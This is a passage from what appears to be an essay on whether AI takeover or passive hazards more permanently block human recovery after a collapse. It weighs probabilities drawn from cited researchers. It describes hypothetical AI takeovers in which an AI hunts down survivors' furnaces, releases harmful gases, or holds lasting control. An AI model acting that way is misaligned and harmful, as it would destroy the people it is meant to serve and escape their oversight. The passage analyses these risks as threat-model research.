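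People could cause lasting damage while fighting an AI. The most extreme measures Gruetzemacher describes include shutting down power and production to prevent something worse, even if doing so causes catastrophic harm. Losing electricity could endanger billions of people. If the shutdown worked, survivors might be free of the AI but have no functioning economy. Greenblatt expects that failed takeovers could kill many people, and the survivors would then face a collapse with no adversary in charge.

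A hazard can also make an adversary's job easier or harder. If cold or contamination forced everyone into a few refuges, an AI would have much less land to watch. But the same collapse could cut off its supply of the parts it needed to keep watching.

### Back to the three claims

Mixed cases are a problem for the claim that only an adversary can permanently block recovery. If an AI broke down after a century, and the gases it had released kept people from rebuilding until everyone had died, a passive hazard would have blocked recovery. A defender could answer that an AI caused the hazard, but then the claim would be about who starts a catastrophe and would no longer depend on continued opposition.

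An adversary still adds something that a passive hazard cannot, because it can use what it learns from finding survivors' furnace in one valley to find the furnace in the next. But this applies only to an adversary that pays attention to survivors, not to one that builds factories over their farmland without noticing them.

The probability claim depends on how often a takeover would lead to the survivors' extinction or to control that outlasts them. If one takeover in ten ended that way, at least 10 percent of takeovers would be unrecoverable, more than three times the 3 percent at the top of Rodriguez's range for collapses. Given Shulman's arguments, one in ten seems low for an AI that can maintain itself. The arguments are less convincing for an AI that still needs millions of human workers.

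But Rodriguez's range assumes a sturdy population. For the fragile population, the earlier combination of scarce fuel, less farmland and a 5,000-year wait already made 91 percent of collapses permanent, so even an adversary that never lost control could add at most nine percentage points.
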